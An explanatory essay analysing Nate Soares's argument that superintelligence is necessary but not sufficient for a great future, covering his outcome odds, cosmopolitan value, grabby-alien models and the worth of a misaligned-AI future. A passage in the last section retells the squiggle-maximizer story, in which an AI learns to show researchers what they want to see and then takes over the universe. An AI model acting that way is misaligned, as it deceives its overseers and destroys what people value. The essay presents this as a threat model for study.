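# Nate Soares's "Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient"

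## What the essay claims and how it scores possible futures

Nate Soares published *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* on the web forum LessWrong on 31 October 2022 (date from the GreaterWrong archive, 2022). The essay argues that humanity's best possible futures require superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at essentially all thinking tasks. Soares also thinks that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone and leave the reachable universe almost worthless, a claim people often take to conflict with the first. The reachable universe, which Soares calls the "universe-shard", is the part of space that a civilization descended from Earth could ever control before it met the cosmic event horizon or the defended borders of an alien civilization.

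Soares is President of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and previously worked at Microsoft and Google, according to his publisher's author page, Hachette's *Nate Soares*. Many readers know him as co-author, with his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Haggstrom calls the book well argued and highly readable in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, put the 2022 essay together from a shorter draft and conversations with Soares, and expanded it. Many of its distinctions are Bensinger's, including the one between strong and weak utopia.

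Soares wrote the essay partly to correct the impression that he opposes superintelligence as such. Readers can easily get that impression from the title of his book and from his institute's public statements. MIRI has reported that its research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. But Soares calls himself a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to carry people beyond their present limits, and he looks forward to a universe of "posthuman minds". According to a footnote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and Yudkowsky later held that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability and should pursue cognitive enhancement instead. That seems to be a view about what has to come first, and it is compatible with the long-run hope of the 2022 essay.

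Soares also doesn't want readers to think that he fears AI because he is attached to the values people happen to hold today. He hopes that human values will mature, that later generations will have goals that would baffle him, and that people will build sentient minds in silicon and treat them with the respect they give to biological people. So he has to explain why he welcomes a strange future but expects the default one to be a disaster.

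### The ranking

Soares begins his explanation by ranking four possibilities for who or what ends up shaping the reachable universe. From worst to best, they are misaligned AI, a random alien species, unboosted humans and aligned superintelligence. A superintelligence is aligned if it aims at what humans would ideally want, and misaligned if it doesn't. Unboosted humans are a humanity that never develops advanced AI or radically enhances its intelligence. Soares has a "vague intuition" that the value of the future drops by a big factor at each step down.

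Soares draws a practical lesson from each step. Because misaligned AI would do far worse than even a random alien species, he concludes that the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the intended goals, is very important. He calls it only plausible that aliens would do much worse than unboosted humans. If so, humanity should not destroy itself and trust aliens to make good use of the space, nor should it try to get a good AI by imitating evolution. Extinction would also waste the stars that aliens could not reach. If the nearest aliens are 500 million light-years away, nobody would use the stars within roughly that distance of Earth. Because unboosted humans would do far worse than aligned superintelligence, he thinks it would be a grave mistake to give up on superintelligence permanently, but he approves of people who argue for waiting until researchers have worked out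 alignment.

### The outcomes and their odds

Words like "drastically worse" leave a lot of room, so Bensinger asked Soares to spread his probabilities over seven outcomes.

| Outcome | What falls under it |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future realizes at least 95% of its potential value. |
| Weak Utopia | The future loses more than 5% of its value, but is at least as good as a reachable universe full of glorious, merely human civilizations, where people lead safer and more satisfying lives and far fewer bad things happen for no reason. |
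| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as a reachable universe full of lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022. |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good, but no worse than an empty universe, and with a lot of conscious experience. |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience. An example is a universe full of tiny molecular squiggles. |
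| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but not as bad as Strong Dystopia. |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible. |

The four scenarios match the four steps of the ranking, with some stipulations. In the aligned case, humanity solves every problem in aiming superintelligence at what people would ideally want. In the unboosted case, Soares imagines that everyone lives in a simulation whose operator keeps blocking the relevant technologies. Without the simulation, he could explain such restraint only by a permanent dictatorship. In the alien case, a random species that has solved its own alignment problem arrives tomorrow and remakes the reachable universe to suit its goals. In the last case, humans build and deploy misaligned superintelligence.

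Soares gave his answers as odds. Dividing each number by the sum of its row gives its probability. The sums are 33 for unboosted humans, 92 for aliens and 10 for misaligned AI. "~0" means a probability above zero but under 0.5%.

| Scenario | Strong Utopia | Weak Utopia | Pretty Good | Conscious Meh | Unconscious Meh | Weak Dystopia | Strong Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned superintelligence | 1 (about 100%) | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
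| Unboosted humans | 1 (3%) | 5 (15%) | 7 (21%) | 5 (15%) | 14 (42%) | 1 (3%) | ~0 |
| Random aliens | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 40 (43%) | 20 (22%) | 25 (27%) | 5 (5%) | ~0 |
| Misaligned AI | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | 1 (10%) | 9 (90%) | ~0 | ~0 |

The last column is empty because a Strong Dystopia would require something that works to make the universe as bad as possible by human standards. Soares thinks that some aliens might produce a future worse than nothing, but he considers even that very far from the exact reverse of what humans want.

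The two middle rows do not obviously support the ranking. Aliens get a 46% chance of an outcome that is at least Pretty Good, and unboosted humans only 39%. This is partly because the row for unboosted humans already includes an 80% chance that aliens or an alien-built AI push humanity aside, so it does not show what humans would do if left alone. The other part of the explanation is that unboosted humans have an 18% chance of some kind of utopia, compared with about 2% for aliens. Whether this outweighs the aliens' advantage lower on the scale depends on how much better a utopia is than a Pretty Good future. The scale does not specify this, since all its boundaries except the 95% line are comparisons without numbers. Moral philosophers still debate the question. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, asks how much value even a common-sense utopia would lose, and treats views on which value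 has an upper bound separately from views on which it has none.

Soares expects a humanity that renounces superintelligence to end up "orders of magnitude" below one that uses it well. But he gives unboosted humans a 3% chance of achieving at least 95% of all potential value. That chance alone is worth nearly 3% of the maximum, so aligned superintelligence can be at most about 35 times better, unless the Weak Dystopias carry a very heavy penalty. This possible inconsistency hardly affects the order of the ranking, and Soares warned that he would probably find some of his numbers inconsistent if he thought about them for longer.

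### The standard of judgment

The essay defines the seven outcomes using the word "value" without explaining it, and at least one early reader gave up on filling in their own estimates for that reason. That reader was advised to use whatever conception of value seemed right. Soares's own numbers use a more definite conception, which combines two ideas.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The proposal starts with all living humans, gives them equal weight, and follows their wishes to the point where those wishes converge. CEV is therefore a loose description of how humanity might find out what to do, not a list of good things. When Soares compares a human future with an alien one, he has in mind the CEV of each species.

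Cosmopolitan value is a standard by which all minds matter, including strange ones, but some uses of the universe are still better than others. *Cosmopolitan value* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a standpoint tolerant of beings and ways of life that seem strange at first, and links it to the idea that humans may now value less than they would if they knew more and reflected longer. Someone who cares about both digital and biological minds is more cosmopolitan than someone who cares only about biological ones. It is difficult to decide where this tolerance should stop, because if a cosmopolitan embraces every difference in values, it is hard to see how they could still prefer one future to another.

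Soares answers that cosmopolitanism has content of its own, and is neither indifference nor an average of everyone's preferences. He imagines three neighbours in space. The ant-people are intelligent, would happily kill humans and lay eggs in their corpses, and refrain only because humans are well defended. The Fuzzies are a weak species, not yet technologically mature, whose planet lies in the ant-people's territory. The Blight is a stretch of universe that looks vaguely like life but has no sentience in it. If the ant-people were about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a cosmopolitan who averaged preferences would give up some compassion for the Fuzzies to meet the ant-people halfway. Soares would go on caring about both species, whatever they felt about humans or each other, and would try to secure the Fuzzies' safety through trade, since war is a wasteful way to settle a conflict. He would keep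 some of the Blight in museums and clean up the rest.

He also holds that cosmopolitan value is complex and therefore easy to fall short of. A precise statement of it would include many separate requirements for the future, though the phrase sounds simple. He sees no reason to expect a random intelligent species to have goals that meet all of them. Perhaps half of the powerful aliens are like the Blight and half are like the ant-people, and both overrun the Fuzzies before the Fuzzies can fully develop. Even a species with some respect for something like cosmopolitan value would probably achieve less than it could alongside humans. Soares therefore gives aliens little chance of reaching either of the two utopias, although he suspects that most would leave the universe better than empty.

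Soares also claims that the standard for judging futures comes from minds, because the universe contains no value system independent of them. He argues that finding a complete set of values written in Morse code in the sand of some planet would give explorers no reason to adopt it. A value that moves people to act must in some sense already be in them, including the values by which they judge their present values to be flawed. Cosmopolitanism is in human minds too, but that doesn't make it only about humans, just as a citizen who rejects nationalism isn't a nationalist merely because the rejection took place in a citizen's head.

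The standard doesn't seem to me to favour humans in whom it benefits, though critics may still suspect disguised favouritism. Under it, the Fuzzies get protection although they offer humans nothing, and so would the ant-people.

By "better", Soares means better according to cosmopolitan values that also give a fair share to human styles of fun in particular. He would care whether a given galaxy went to humans or to an alien neighbour. If humanity's territory were three times the size of the aliens', he would probably not hand over a third of it to make the shares equal, because he expects most of the value in a mixed universe to come from the humans and from the contact between the two groups. He accepts that an ant-person would score the same futures differently, and claims only that humans have no other standard to appeal to.

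A harder problem is that humans differ among themselves. *Your terminal values are complex and not objective* points out that one person's cosmopolitanism is full of concepts from that person's culture, and that many people in other places and times do not share it. CEV is supposed to handle this if people's values converge on reflection. In a discussion under *The goal should be to cause the future to be great on its own terms*, one participant denied that all human values would converge. Another replied that a Catholic and a hedonic utilitarian (who counts only pleasure and suffering) could still converge, since a Catholic who reflected for long enough would stop being Catholic. That reply assumes that Catholicism is false, and neither participant had a way to test their prediction. If human values do not converge, "what humans would ideally want" has no single meaning, and even the near-certain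 Strong Utopia in the top row depends on whose ideals the AI serves.

Soares also suspects that, by this standard, a future in which humans meet aliens would be better than one in which they are alone, even though humans would control less of the universe. One commenter found this puzzling, because a civilization with the whole reachable universe to itself could simulate evolution, befriend whatever species emerged and give them as much territory as it chose. The commenter is right that such a civilization would have more options. Soares could answer that part of the value lies in meeting minds that humans did not make, and in those minds getting their fair share of the universe. But the benefit would then depend on a view about fairness and independence that he treats as unsettled.

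### Objections to the scoring

Another commenter asked whether the top and bottom rows were true by definition, since a good outcome follows automatically if "aligned" means that the AI brings about what people would ideally want, and "misaligned" already sounds bad. The response was that this is mostly right for the aligned row, which serves as a baseline for exposing differences in how people use words like "good" and "ideally", though even there some room for disagreement remains. A third reader cut the odds of a good outcome by about half because many parties might each have an aligned AI and still follow short-sighted incentives that lead to ruin.

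The reply defended the essay's position on misaligned AI. It used the term for any superintelligence that takes permanent control and does something other than exactly what people wanted. The result could in principle be close to their wishes or very different. An AI that happened to do exactly what people wanted, without any effort on their part, would count as aligned by default. This definition explains most or all of the ~0 under Strong Utopia. It doesn't rule out a Weak Utopia or a Pretty Good future, so the low odds there are a prediction about how far such an AI's goals would be from human ones.

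The bluntest critic called the whole exercise "fanfiction". The critic focused on a related estimate, Soares's 90% probability that fewer than 1% of a large batch of random superintelligences would be conscious. Nobody has observed a superintelligence or can measure consciousness, the critic objected, so a number like 90% has no basis and may sway readers anyway. A defender answered that the figure describes how strongly Soares believes the claim and was never meant as a measurement. Soares largely agrees, saying that his numbers are rough and off-the-cuff but more informative than "likely" or "unlikely". He also explains that he said 90% because he is unsure of his general theory of consciousness, not because he expects a few AIs in every batch to be conscious. Similarly, someone can think there is a small chance that objects can travel faster than light without expecting one baseball in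 a billion to do so.

This defence works for the broad contrasts in the table, and a note highlighting the essay on LessWrong praised it for moving the conversation beyond "are we doomed or not?". The defence works less well for the entries of ~0. In the row for misaligned AI, Soares gives five of the seven outcomes less than half a percent each, which is very confident for numbers he describes as unstable. A reader who shares his general outlook but trusts such judgments less would move some probability from the two Meh outcomes to the others. Even a few percent on Pretty Good or Weak Utopia would change the row's expected value considerably.

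## Why a great future is said to need superintelligence

Soares gives two reasons for thinking that humanity cannot reach its best futures without superintelligence. First, aliens, or an AI that aliens built, would probably eventually take the reachable universe from a humanity that lacked superintelligence. Second, even if nobody took it, unaided human minds would make much poorer use of it. Soares doesn't believe that humanity will go without superintelligence forever, and he discusses the possibility only to show what humanity would lose if it did.

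### The argument from aliens

Soares considers two possibilities. If life rarely evolves, there are no aliens to meet, and humans could have appeared at any time when the universe allowed complex chemistry. If life evolves readily, some civilizations will expand, because more matter and energy help with almost any goal. They will eventually occupy all the available space and prevent new species from arising there, so any species in such a universe has to arise early.

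Humans seem to be early. Soares guesses that intelligent life appeared on Earth within roughly a billion years of first becoming possible anywhere. It might have appeared about 100 million years sooner if evolution had not got "hung up on dinosaurs". He calls this weak-to-moderate evidence that life evolves readily and that humans will one day meet aliens.

Soares uses the same dates to estimate how far away aliens are. Expansionist aliens should travel at an appreciable fraction of the speed of light, so if many of them had arisen 100 million years before humans and within 100 million light-years, one would have consumed Earth by now. He therefore expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away, with a head start in years no greater than their distance in light-years. The limit on the head start follows more directly than the distance does, because a species that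 took to space only ten million years ago could live 20 million light-years away and not have reached Earth yet. Ruling out such neighbours requires a further assumption that species this close together would have been arising throughout the 100 million years, so that some of them would have started early enough to reach Earth by now.

Soares credits many of these ideas to the economist Robin Hanson, though he says he had not read Hanson's paper on "grabby aliens". That paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), defines grabby civilizations as ones that expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they hold, and keep it unless another such civilization displaces them. The paper's model has three unknown quantities.

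The chance of advanced life rises steeply with time if it depends on "hard steps", evolutionary transitions that would on average take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If advanced life needs *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T* to the power *n*. With six steps, the middle estimate of Hanson and colleagues, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most advanced life should therefore arise far in the future, on planets around long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 billion years. Grabby civilizations would explain why humans are here so early, because advanced life could arise on a planet only before such a civilization reached it.

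The other unknowns are how often grabby civilizations arise and how fast they expand. Hanson and colleagues estimate how often they arise by treating the present as a typical date for one to begin. They estimate the speed from the fact that astronomers see no alien territory in the sky. Slowly expanding civilizations would appear as patches much larger than the full moon, while light from very fast ones would arrive only shortly before they do. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light therefore fit the evidence badly. On these estimates, grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, likewise puts the distance to such civilizations at around a billion light-years.

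That fits Soares's lower limit of 100 million light-years, but the reasoning differs. In Hanson's model, life does not arise easily, and a grabby civilization appears about once in a million galaxies. Soares's two possibilities leave out this case, in which intelligent life is very unlikely on any given planet but still common enough to fill the universe.

Two papers have since questioned the hard-steps model. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. They suggest that humans came late in Earth's habitable period because the planet took billions of years to develop an environment that complex organisms could live in. They do not claim to have falsified the older model. If they are right, Hanson's timing loses its basis, but intelligent life also becomes likelier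 elsewhere, so meeting aliens would be no less likely. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the hard steps but reduces them to two or three by allowing for the long delays between a biological innovation and its effects on the planet. That is near the lowest number for which Hanson's puzzle remains. With two steps, and planets that stay habitable for up to 20 billion years, humans would still be among roughly the earliest 12% of advanced life.

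In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) asks how often self-spreading technology would have to arise to fill the universe, without relying on hard steps. If the technology spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and could first arise 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one origin per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by today. If it spreads at close to the speed of light, one origin per billion galaxies would be enough.

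Kipping's result shows how rare expansion could be and still matter, but it doesn't show that expansion has ever happened. To estimate the probability that it has, one has to reason from the fact that humans exist in unoccupied space, and there is no agreed way to do that. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. Kipping assumes that civilizations are more common where self-spreading technology is more common, so a higher rate of origin λ means more observers but less room for them. The weight on each rate is then proportional to λ*e*^(−*k*λ), where *k* is a constant, and is highest at the rate that fills about 63% of the universe. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random draw from the observers who actually exist, and Kipping finds that our existence is then only weak evidence either way.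 One forum writer extended Hanson's model and, using self-indication, became almost certain that humanity's future territory will contain other expanding civilizations. Using self-sampling, the same writer was about 85% confident that it won't, though this depended heavily on whether planets around long-lived stars can support life.

### How Soares gets the odds for unboosted humans

Soares's 80% chance that aliens or their AI would push humanity aside seems too confident, given the disagreement over how to reason about such things. His view of what would happen when the two civilizations met is easier to accept. A civilization whose minds and technology had reached their physical limits would overpower one whose minds had stayed at the human level. If humans had aligned superintelligence, both sides would be at the limit, and Soares expects they would trade, since neither could easily destroy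 a rival spread across many galaxies.

Soares divides the 80% into a 50% chance that evolved aliens take over and a 30% chance that misaligned AI built by aliens does. This split reflects what he calls a wild guess that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with AI. He admits he has little argument for this guess. He suspects many species are smarter or better coordinated than humans are at the same stage. A hive mind, for example, would not need to rush.

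In the remaining 20% of cases, humans keep control, and Soares puts the odds from Strong Utopia to Strong Dystopia at 10:50:2:5:5:1:~0. For the other two cases, he can reuse his odds for random aliens and for misaligned AI. Weighting each set of probabilities by its case's likelihood and adding them up gives nearly the row he published. For Strong Utopia, the sum is 0.2 × 13.7% + 0.5 × 1.1% + 0.3 × 0%, or 3.3%.

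| Who ends up in control | Strong Utopia | Weak Utopia | Pretty Good | Conscious Meh | Unconscious Meh | Weak Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (weight 20%) | 13.7% | 68.5% | 2.7% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Aliens (weight 50%) | 1.1% | 1.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 27.2% | 5.4% |
| Alien-built misaligned AI (weight 30%) | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | 10% | 90% | ~0 |
| Weighted sum | 3.3% | 14.2% | 22.3% | 15.2% | 42.0% | 3.0% |
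| Soares's rounded row (1:5:7:5:14:1) | 3.0% | 15.2% | 21.2% | 15.2% | 42.4% | 3.0% |

More than four fifths of the chance of Strong Utopia comes from cases where humans keep control, although these have only a fifth of the weight. Soares is unusually hopeful about humanity if nobody interferes with it. He gives it an 82% chance of a Weak Utopia or better, and remarks that the people around him tend to expect it to create dystopias or kill itself.

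His hope depends on people always being able to leave. If groups of pilgrims can set out for new stars whenever their institutions decay, he expects that some will eventually find good ways of living and spread them widely. Without that freedom, he sees a big chance that humanity gets stuck in something like a permanent totalitarian regime. Even if things go well, people would have to do what a superintelligence would have done, "but the long way", with absurdly large numbers of them working together very slowly. One commenter understood the scenario to allow mind uploading (running human minds on computers) and considered the 82% figure unlikely without it.

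### Is the loss really "orders of magnitude"?

Soares's second reason for wanting superintelligence is that human minds are limited. People can hold fewer than ten items in working memory, while a larger mind might attend to millions of complex thoughts and the relations between them. Deciding what the future should look like is a subtle problem, and better thinkers would solve it better. An aligned superintelligence need not make every decision, and Soares finds it plausible that it would set up some guardrails and hand many choices back to people. But his default guess is that giving up superintelligence altogether would make the future orders of magnitude worse.

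A definition from MacAskill makes this claim easier to test. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. By the same logic, if doing without superintelligence makes the future a hundred times worse, one should prefer a 1% chance of the best future, and otherwise extinction, to humanity's prospects without superintelligence.

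Soares's numbers do not support that preference. Humans left alone have about a 14% chance of a Strong Utopia, which realizes at least 95% of all potential value. This chance alone is worth 13% of the maximum, even before counting the 68% chance of a Weak Utopia. Aligned superintelligence can therefore be at most about eight times better, which is less than one order of magnitude. Only a very heavy penalty for the 1.4% chance of a Weak Dystopia would change this. Including the danger from aliens raises the bound to the earlier figure of about 35. On these figures, the limits of human minds cut the chance of a Strong Utopia by a factor of seven, and aliens cut it by a further factor of four.

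Soares expected to find inconsistencies in his numbers. He could keep the phrase "orders of magnitude" by lowering the 14% to 1% or less and giving most Weak Utopias a very low value. Someone who trusts the 14% more than the phrase should conclude that superintelligence would make the future several times better, which is still an enormous difference when the reachable universe is at stake.

Soares's estimates for aliens raise a similar problem. He suspects that a future run by aliens would be orders of magnitude less valuable than one run by unaided humans. But he gives aliens a 1% chance of Strong Utopia, so if we ignore Weak Dystopias, aligned superintelligence can be at most about a hundred times better than aliens. That factor has to cover both the gap between superintelligence and unaided humans and the gap between unaided humans and aliens, so the two gaps can't each be several orders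 of magnitude.

### Delay, self-destruction and narrower tools

One commenter objected that Soares moved too quickly from "humans don't have AI" to "aliens will overpower them". If the meeting is hundreds of millions of years away, the commenter argued, people have time to raise their intelligence a little with each generation and reach the limits of technology. The reply was that human-like minds would run out of things they can understand and build long before they reached the limits of physics, and that even with equal fleets, a superintelligence would win because it could direct any number of tiny machines at once. This reply works if human intelligence stays roughly where it is. If people kept breeding smarter people for a million years, they would fall outside Soares's scenario, which excludes radical enhancement.

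The same commenter observed that a 500-year pause would lose humanity almost nothing. Soares mentions a sphere of stars around Earth with a radius of about 250 million light-years. If humanity expands at nearly the speed of light, starting 500 years late loses about six millionths of that volume. The essay's defender agreed at once, since the essay is about never building superintelligence rather than delaying it.

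Most aliens may also destroy themselves before they reach anyone. How much this would help depends on how they do it. War would leave their stars unused, but a misaligned AI that killed them might expand just as fast as they would have. Suppose misaligned AI takes over in 55% of cases and evolved aliens in only 25%. The chance of Strong Utopia then falls only slightly, from 3.3% to 3.0%, while the chance of a Pretty Good future falls by half, to about 11%. In Hanson's model, civilizations that die out quietly do not change the forecast, because he estimates the number of expanding ones directly.

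A different objection is that narrower AI could provide most of the benefit. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that humanity stop short of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Governments would cap the computation used to train and run AI, and make developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems. Developers could still build what Aguirre calls Tool AI, which may be extremely capable as long as people can control it, and could transform medicine and speed up science.

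Soares already grants part of this, saying that the outlook for humans without superintelligence depends a lot on how much AI assistance we assume they have. Good tools would raise the odds in the first row of the table. It's less clear that they would help against a superintelligent rival, because people would have to stay in control of the tools, which would slow them down. Aguirre is concerned with the next few decades rather than with this question. He leaves open that humanity may eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely.

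### Whether alignment would be enough

Aguirre also thinks many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment and AI reliably did what people want. A few companies could absorb most economic and social activity, and rival powers might go to war to stop each other from gaining a decisive advantage. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise rejects the common view that outcomes are all-or-nothing and depend on alignment alone.

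A commenter on Soares's essay worried that whoever happened to be in the right place, perhaps a head of government or a corporate board, might seize power and aim the AI at their own ends. The commenter thought this could reduce the future's value by anything from 20% to far more than 100%. The reply was that selfishness cannot explain so large a loss, because less than a hundredth of a galaxy could satisfy the selfish desires of every living person, and a dictator would gain nothing by making the rest of the universe worse. That is a good answer to greed, but a ruler might also be cruel, or sincerely devoted to a bad ideology, and would then have a reason to impose their will everywhere. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests some protections, such as military AI from several providers and AI that refuses to help with coups.

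Good intentions may not be enough to make the future great. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but that if it does, the future will probably achieve less than 10% of its possible value. Taking those figures as exactly 80% and 10%, eliminating the risk of catastrophe would gain 2% of the best feasible value (20% of 10%). Making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 72% (80% of 90%), which is 36 times as much.

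MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time, with no war and little suffering. They argue it could still miss most of the value that is possible. It might be billions of times smaller than a civilization spread over a galaxy. People might own digital minds as property, or wrongly deny them any moral claims. They might fill the stars with blissful beings who know and achieve nothing when knowledge and achievement are what matter, or pursue knowledge and achievement when bliss is what matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of a future as a product of many factors, so one serious error can remove most of it. A future that scored 60% on each of five factors would keep only about 8% of its potential value.

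This need not contradict Soares's near-certainty of a Strong Utopia under aligned superintelligence, because his definition of alignment already includes the wisdom that MacAskill fears will be missing. An AI that faithfully obeys its owners would not count as aligned in this sense. If "aligned" has its everyday meaning of doing what the operators ask, Soares's first row is far too optimistic. Soares's standard could also be hard to meet. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would struggle to give sensible instructions to something so much more intelligent than they are, whether or not it wanted to follow them.

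### Halting and renouncing

In 2022 Soares already favoured delay, but he doubted that governments could hold superintelligence back for long. The most promising idea he had heard was to use one of the first powerful AIs to stop others from spreading, which would require aligning at least that one. MIRI's 2024 strategy update instead seeks an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) also calls for an international halt. He mainly changed his mind about how to achieve delay. A shorter timetable adds to the urgency. MIRI says in *The Problem* that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

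The difference between a halt and permanent renunciation matters a great deal under Soares's numbers. Suppose that misaligned AI is worth roughly nothing, and that never building superintelligence is worth 3% of the maximum. If the only choice were between building it now and never building it, a developer with a 5% chance of success should go ahead. (The chance needed to justify going ahead rises if Weak Utopias and Pretty Good futures are worth much.) But if humanity can wait 500 years and lose only a few millionths of the maximum, the same developer should wait even for a tiny improvement in the odds. This calculation ignores the people who would die in the meantime and the risk that a long halt becomes a dictatorship or never ends. Those harms are serious, but they would have to be very large to justify a gamble with a 95% chance of losing everything.

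Soares's probability estimates imply that even giving up superintelligence forever would be better than building a misaligned one. But he would accept a superintelligence that made large decisions by itself, provided it aimed at what people would want on reflection, and he would consider it a tragedy if humanity rejected such a superintelligence forever in order to stay in charge.

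## Why misaligned AI is expected to leave little of value

Soares assigns nearly all of his probability for misaligned AI to the two Meh outcomes, a range that includes futures of moderate value. But he expects a future at the bottom of that range, "a wasteland of molecular squiggles", and his argument starts with where a mind's values come from.

### How evolution and training shape goals

Minds selected for producing some result need not end up wanting that result. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans use contraception and want things like friendship and music. Soares calls such goals "shatterings" of the original target, and he expects AI training to produce them too. Developers adjust a system until it scores well, and the system keeps whatever drives happened to produce the scores.

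Soares expects aliens to do better than misaligned AI, even if evolution and AI training both miss their targets, because the process that made aliens resembles the one that made humans. Evolution favours patterns that last and spread over generations. AI developers in a race will favour whatever makes a system smart soonest, which probably means scoring well on tasks they think need intelligence. Evolved creatures are also more likely to develop from something like a genome. A genome is much too small to describe a finished brain, so it can supply only rough drives and a capacity to learn. AI training instead adjusts the whole network directly.

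Aliens are also more likely than AIs to have evolved in societies, which might matter if Soares is right about the origin of human kindness. He guesses that our ancestors came to care about others in general as a workable shortcut, because they depended on people outside their families and could not calculate exactly how much they would gain from each good deed. They also became powerful too quickly for natural selection to limit their generosity to what benefited them. An AI that learns to score well on tests need not depend on anyone in this way.

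Soares doesn't think developers could fix this by putting AIs in a pen together and rewarding them for proliferating. He expects that the AIs would still be built very differently from animals, that the developers would make mistakes in designing the pen, and that the resulting AI would still kill everyone.

This comparison is based on one known technological species, and Soares admits that his guess about aliens could easily be wrong. Sharing some values with humans can even make a mind more dangerous, because a species that cares about conscious experience might fill its territory with terrible experiences instead of wonderful ones. He therefore considers a Weak Dystopia more likely under aliens than under misaligned AI.

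Even if AI goals overlap less with human values than alien goals do, they might still overlap somewhat. *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?* defends the stronger claim that they won't. Evolution had no way to make a mind that wanted only to maximize its genetic fitness. Likewise, the post argues, powerful training on an arbitrary task will not produce interesting goals unless developers seriously change how the search works. It compares hoping otherwise to hoping that puddles on a countertop will reassemble into ice cubes. The analogy works only if interesting goals are extremely rare among the goals that training could produce, and one commenter thought that human values might be more generic than they look. Another observed that some humans would find many things cool, such as warp drives and Dyson spheres (structures that capture a star's energy), though the commenter did not place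 much value on them.

### The squiggle maximizer

The best-known picture of a worthless future is the paperclip maximizer, an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Soares quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the popular version, in which the AI began as the manager of a paperclip factory, distorts the original example.

In Yudkowsky's version, researchers try to teach an AI something harmless, perhaps to obey orders safely, and they patch each misbehaviour they notice. Eventually the AI understands people well enough to predict what the researchers want to see, and from then on they can learn little from its good behaviour. It keeps improving itself, and its final goal develops from something that once concerned a reward counter on a computer chip. Under that goal, the best thing to make from each bit of matter happens to be a tiny molecule shaped roughly like a paperclip. Soares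 prefers to call the AI a "molecular squiggle maximizer".

He also calls the story "comically conjunctive", because it strings together far too many specific events to be a forecast. He uses it to show how little the development of such an AI resembles the evolution of an animal. How uniform the result is depends on the form of the goal. If an AI values each copy of some small pattern, its best plan is to find the version that takes the fewest resources and repeat it everywhere. A goal that included variety would lead to a different universe. Soares expects AI goals to be simpler than evolved ones, though he allows that some aliens' goals may be simple too.

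### Optimization without experience

Soares thinks a misaligned AI would probably experience nothing. If it enjoyed making squiggles, a universe full of them might still be worth something. He sees consciousness as a fairly contingent result of human evolution, and suspects that its mechanism includes at least one crude mental shortcut that developers aiming only for intelligence would be unlikely to reproduce.

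Soares imagines a time machine to show that optimization doesn't require experience. The machine outputs a random sequence of actions, and if a chosen outcome fails to occur, it resets time and tries another sequence. If the chosen outcome is a universe full of paperclips, the only history that remains is one in which the random actions happened to start a paperclip industry, launch self-copying spacecraft and defend the enterprise from anyone who wanted to stop it. The machine does no planning, learning or thinking, even though its actions would look to an observer like those of a brilliant strategist.

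The example adapts Yudkowsky's "Outcome Pump", which resets time until the desired outcome occurs and breaks down if that outcome is too improbable. A footnote to Soares's essay fixes a gap in this version. If someone asks the pump for paperclips and it breaks down, the result is consistent, because paperclips were then an improbable result of using the pump. But it would also be consistent for the paperclips to appear, and the description doesn't determine which happens. In the corrected version, the machine tries random actions and breaks down only after an absurdly large number of failures, so it will find any physically possible outcome.

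Soares says that nobody can build such a machine. The example shows that powerful optimization without consciousness is possible in principle, not that it is likely. A real superintelligence would have to find good plans with limited computation. It might need to model its own thinking to do so, and people disagree about whether such self-modelling would involve conscious experience.

Soares also warns against inferring experience from behaviour. Suppose that what mattered morally was silently telling oneself "I sneezed" after every sneeze. A dog's sneeze would not show that dogs do this too, even though dogs and humans sneeze for the same ancestral reasons, because the explanation for the sneeze doesn't involve the silent remark. An AI's apparent emotions might likewise have an explanation that doesn't involve feeling. This is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't establish any particular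 probability. Soares says his own estimates depend on a partial theory of consciousness that he does not set out.

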